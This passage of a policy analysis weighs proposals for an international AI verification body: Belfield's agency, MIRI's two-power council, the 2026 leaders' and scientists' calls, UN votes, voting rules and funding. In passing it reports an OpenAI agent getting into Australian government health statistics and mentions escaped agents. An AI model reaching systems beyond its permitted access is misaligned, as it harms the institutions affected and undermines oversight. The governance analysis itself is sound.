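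Members of the biological weapons treaty had already accepted the ban when they began to discuss inspections, so a government could block the inspections and remain a member in good standing. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification as its foundation. Negotiators could also avoid the biological weapons treaty's problem, for example by delaying the limits on AI until each member has admitted inspectors to its declared sites and let them complete a first count of the chips.

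## Who would accept a global AI body

Members of an AI agreement have to decide who employs its inspectors and who acts on their reports before they can rely on those inspectors. In 2025 and 2026, proposals for a global institution ranged from a register of security incidents to a two-government council that could ban large training runs. The United States rejects global AI governance altogether.

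### From testing institutes to an agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from what governments already have. He proposes an International AI Agency and describes five phases for building it:

1. National institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share information and run tests together.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to turn shared methods into common standards, including risk thresholds.
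4. Monitoring begins, at first by comparing what companies promised to publish with what they published.
5. Auditors visit large data centres, for instance to check that nobody has tampered with monitoring features in the chips.

Belfield's agency would examine companies and data centres, whereas the International AI Organization (IAIO) that Trager and colleagues proposed would certify countries. Belfield considers this a difference of degree. His agency would also help countries gain access to AI, as the IAEA promotes civil nuclear energy.

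A separate agreement on chips would pressure governments. To buy 20,000 advanced chips, for example, Brazil would first need the agency to certify its rules for frontier AI. If Brazil later shut out the auditors, it would get no more chips, but those it already had would keep working. This threat would matter little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

The institutes have completed the first phase and part of the second. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments said they hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit, in France, but the institutes' July 2026 guidance still has no pass mark. Belfield had expected test results to reduce disagreement about how dangerous frontier AI is. Governments now have much more evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face, but they still disagree about who should have authority to act on it.

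Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project, which would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. China would then have to accept audits from an agency whose leading members were building AI without it.

### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, would start with the two strongest countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely.

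The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Trager and colleagues suggested that licensing might begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, so MIRI's draft would ban runs that the IAIO's members would license. The draft would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

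Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with power over AI development could join later, but until then every decision would need the consent of both countries. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues do not specify those means, which would worry any country not on the council.

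Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their case rests on the judgements that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody is on course to control such systems in time. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would mainly see the costs, which they say include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and powers that authoritarian governments could abuse.

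### The calls of autumn 2026

The 22 leaders who asked for a new institution in September 2026 left much more undecided. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The list published on 21 September included no one from the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, but others could still sign.

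The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The leaders who signed did not say whether the institution would enable verification by sending inspectors or only by training the staff of national institutes, and this vagueness probably made the text easier to sign.

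In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower role, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). It would set containment standards for models that are good at hacking and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. Governments might accept such a body sooner because it would not have to judge whether a model is too capable for release. But it would need a way to learn about incidents that developers would rather hide.

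On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

A year also looks optimistic. In September 2024 governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. They settled the details in August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and appointed the panel's members in February 2026. It therefore took about 17 months to create a panel that writes reports and has no inspectors or power over companies.

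### What the main powers want

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of 194 statements in the UN's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

At that meeting the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In February another American official, Lauren Lovelace, had said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, AP (2026) reported. She offered instead to support cooperation among like-minded nations. The American position therefore allows voluntary groups and bilateral talks such as those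 with China. The worry about authoritarian influence would be reasonable if an international body could choose which American data centres to inspect, but it is a weak objection to the UN's scientific panel, which has two Americans and two Chinese among its 40 members and cannot inspect anything.

China wants limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, with the UN at the centre. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian technology site CNews. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. China would probably have more influence over the agenda and staff of an organisation it founded and hosted than over a UN body. Neither proposal commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

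The European Union relies mainly on its own law. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. Three weeks earlier, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the September call for a possible world institution. The two positions are compatible if the EU sees a world body as a way to reach developers its law does not cover. The Act gives the Commission power over companies that sell models in Europe, but much less over a model that an American company is still testing in the United States.

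Britain hopes to act as an honest broker when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a fairly small group that includes both leading AI powers, the United States and China, as well as Russia, India, and the European and African Unions. But it works by consensus, so the United States could block anything resembling global governance. Britain also depends on American goodwill for its own institute's access to models, which will make it harder to press Washington.

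### Two votes at the UN

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

In November these countries split over a Russian draft on the same panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN's press release, while the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports 42 in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

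Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to TASS. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies, and calls for developing countries to have wider access to the technology. It does not cover military uses.

The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence separate UN talks on digital policy before they had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as pretexts for delay, particularly on sharing technology.

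Chumakov may be partly right, since procedural objections suit countries whose companies would have to share their technology. But most of these countries had supported the panel in February. Mexico, which voted for the Russian draft, also asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Norway, Canada and Australia voted against the draft two months after their leaders signed the call for a possible world institution. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how many governments would accept an international verifier.

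The full Assembly is due to vote in December, and the same numbers would be enough to adopt the resolution. The resolution would not oblige any country to admit an inspector or accept a test result. The 79 supporters made up 58% of those voting yes or no, less than the two-thirds majority the Assembly needs for its most important decisions.

### Votes, expertise and consequences

A government is more likely to accept a verifier's findings if it had a vote on the rules, can check the evidence, and has some say over risks to its own people. Governments often meet only some of these conditions.

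Many countries have had no say in international AI initiatives outside the UN. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven of these initiatives, including the declaration from the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Many of those 118 belong to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that, together with China, claims in its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) to represent two thirds of the world's nations. The bloc welcomed the panel in 2025 but wanted developing countries to take a full part in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

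A country can have a vote and still lack the expertise to check a finding. The UN's panel can help, since Guterres chose its members from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. In September the panel published an account of the attack on Hugging Face. But its job is to assess existing research, so it cannot demand a developer's logs or rerun a test.

Decisions about AI can affect countries that had no part in them. For instance, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's health statistics, and Australia had no authority over OpenAI. A strict global rule can also harm outsiders. Under MIRI's draft, a country that had never trained a large model could lose the chance to do so because two other governments considered training one too dangerous.

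| Arrangement | Who votes | Who could check | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, with one vote each | The few members with capable institutes | Almost no country |
| Board like the IAEA's | 35 members, some in reserved seats | The agency's inspectors | Members without a seat |
| MIRI's council at the start | The United States and China | Inspectors and both countries' intelligence services | Every other country |
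| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Several members' institutes | Countries outside these groups |

Suppose an AI agency has 100 members with equal votes, and ten of them host large data centres. The other 90 could impose any inspection they liked, and the ten hosts would probably leave. If votes depended on each member's amount of compute, the hosts could ignore everyone else.

A double majority would avoid both outcomes by requiring the support of at least six hosts and 46 other members. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a similar rule. Its members can vote to tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already controls, but only with a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most other members.

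This arrangement would work better for setting standards than for judging breaches, because five hosts could block a finding against one of their group. The agency's technical staff should therefore be able to publish findings without a vote, with members voting only on the penalty.

### Would outsiders obey a small club?

Two governments can agree on a rule faster than 193 can, but the rule may not work for long without other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also estimate that the next developer might catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere.

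A simple calculation gives a similar result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the compute that the club's best model needed could match that model after about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10), and one with a hundredth could match it after about 4.2 years. This assumes that the outsider learns the better methods and gets no more chips. The club would have that long to cut off the outsider's supplies or persuade it to join.

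Countries outside an international body still obey it when it controls something they need. The Financial Action Task Force has about forty members, but almost every country follows its rules to some extent because banks consult its lists of high-risk countries. Access to chips could give an AI body similar influence while a few countries control the supply. But Brazil has resisted stricter nuclear inspections, partly because the countries with nuclear weapons have not given them up. An AI body would face the same complaint if it stopped other countries from training large models while its members kept using the best existing ones. MIRI's draft reduces this problem by applying the ban to the United States and China too, but those two countries would still start with the strongest models.

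The Montreal Protocol shows how a club can grow. About two dozen governments signed it in 1987, and it restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The trade restrictions alone had not persuaded either country. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to expand, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, while a developer under a training limit may have nothing comparable to sell.

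How many countries need to take part also depends on the rule. Few countries could train a frontier model soon, so a training limit could work for a while without most of the world taking part. Reporting rules need many more members, because an escaped agent can enter a computer anywhere and a criminal can run a downloaded model from almost any country. It would make sense for a small group to begin with training limits and for incident reporting to be open to every country from the start.

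### Regional institutes

Regional institutes could give smaller countries some of the expertise they lack. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and a summit in Kigali the next year backed an African AI council and a proposed $60 billion fund. Malaysia has promoted an AI safety network for ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states. In 2023 Latin American governments agreed in Santiago to work towards a regional council on AI. These plans are mostly about skills, computing, ethics and economic growth, so the regional bodies would need more staff and powers to carry out verification.

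Sharing an institute would save money. Suppose a useful institute needs 30 specialists at $100,000 a year each. If each of Africa's 54 UN member states had one, they would need 1,620 specialists and pay $162 million a year in salaries. A single shared institute with 90 specialists would cost $9 million a year, or about $167,000 per country, before computing costs. It could also hire people who know the languages in which automated scorers have made the most mistakes.

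The institute would still need access to models to test. The September call asks companies to give "qualified evaluators" enough access, but does not say who decides which evaluators qualify. If Washington or the companies decided, they could exclude an African institute without explaining why. Blind tests like those for chemical laboratories would let the institute prove its competence and make it harder to justify refusing access.

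Regional bodies also differ in what they can decide and how independent they are. ASEAN works by consensus and avoids interfering in its members' affairs, so an ASEAN institute would probably find it easier to publish test results than to declare a member in breach of the standards. The African Union depends on outside donors for much of its programme spending. Other countries would doubt an African institute's findings about Chinese models if China had paid for its computers, or about an American developer's models if that developer had.

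### Who would pay?

The UN is short of money for a new agency. The General Assembly approved a $3.45 billion budget for 2026, which the United Nations says largely reflects proposed cuts of 15% in resources and nearly 19% in staff. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026) reports that members owed a record $1.57 billion in dues at the end of 2025 and that Guterres warned the organisation could run out of cash by July. Money also affects who can take part. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the second Global Dialogue.

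Suppose an AI inspectorate costs $200 million a year, a little more than the IAEA's regular verification budget. Under the UN's current formula for member contributions, the United States would pay 22% and China 20%. If the United States withheld its $44 million after an unwelcome finding, a reserve covering a year or two of spending would give the agency time to find other money.

A fee on chips could replace these contributions. Raising $200 million from 4 million chips a year would require a fee of $50 per chip, or about 0.17% of a $30,000 price. But governments of the countries where chips are designed or made would have to collect the fee, so they could withhold it. The agency would also earn more when companies sold more chips, which is an awkward incentive for a body that may have to recommend limits on their use. A fixed budget, with any surplus going into the reserve, would weaken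 that incentive.

Developers could easily fund the agency themselves, but then it would depend on the companies it checked. Belfield expects frontier regulation to focus on five to ten of the largest companies, so losing one company's payments would hurt the agency's budget. These companies have a legitimate interest in common rules, but they would gain most from rules that were uniform and lenient.

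Even if the agency were barred from taking company money, it would still depend on companies for information, because developers run many of the tests and hold the logs. Governments already turn to companies for advice. In November, for example, a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Security Council how quickly attackers can now exploit newly discovered software flaws. Such evidence is useful, but officials who hear mainly from companies will tend to worry about the problems that companies choose to measure. The incident register that the scientists want would partly remedy this if victims could report to it directly, without waiting for the developer to disclose what happened.
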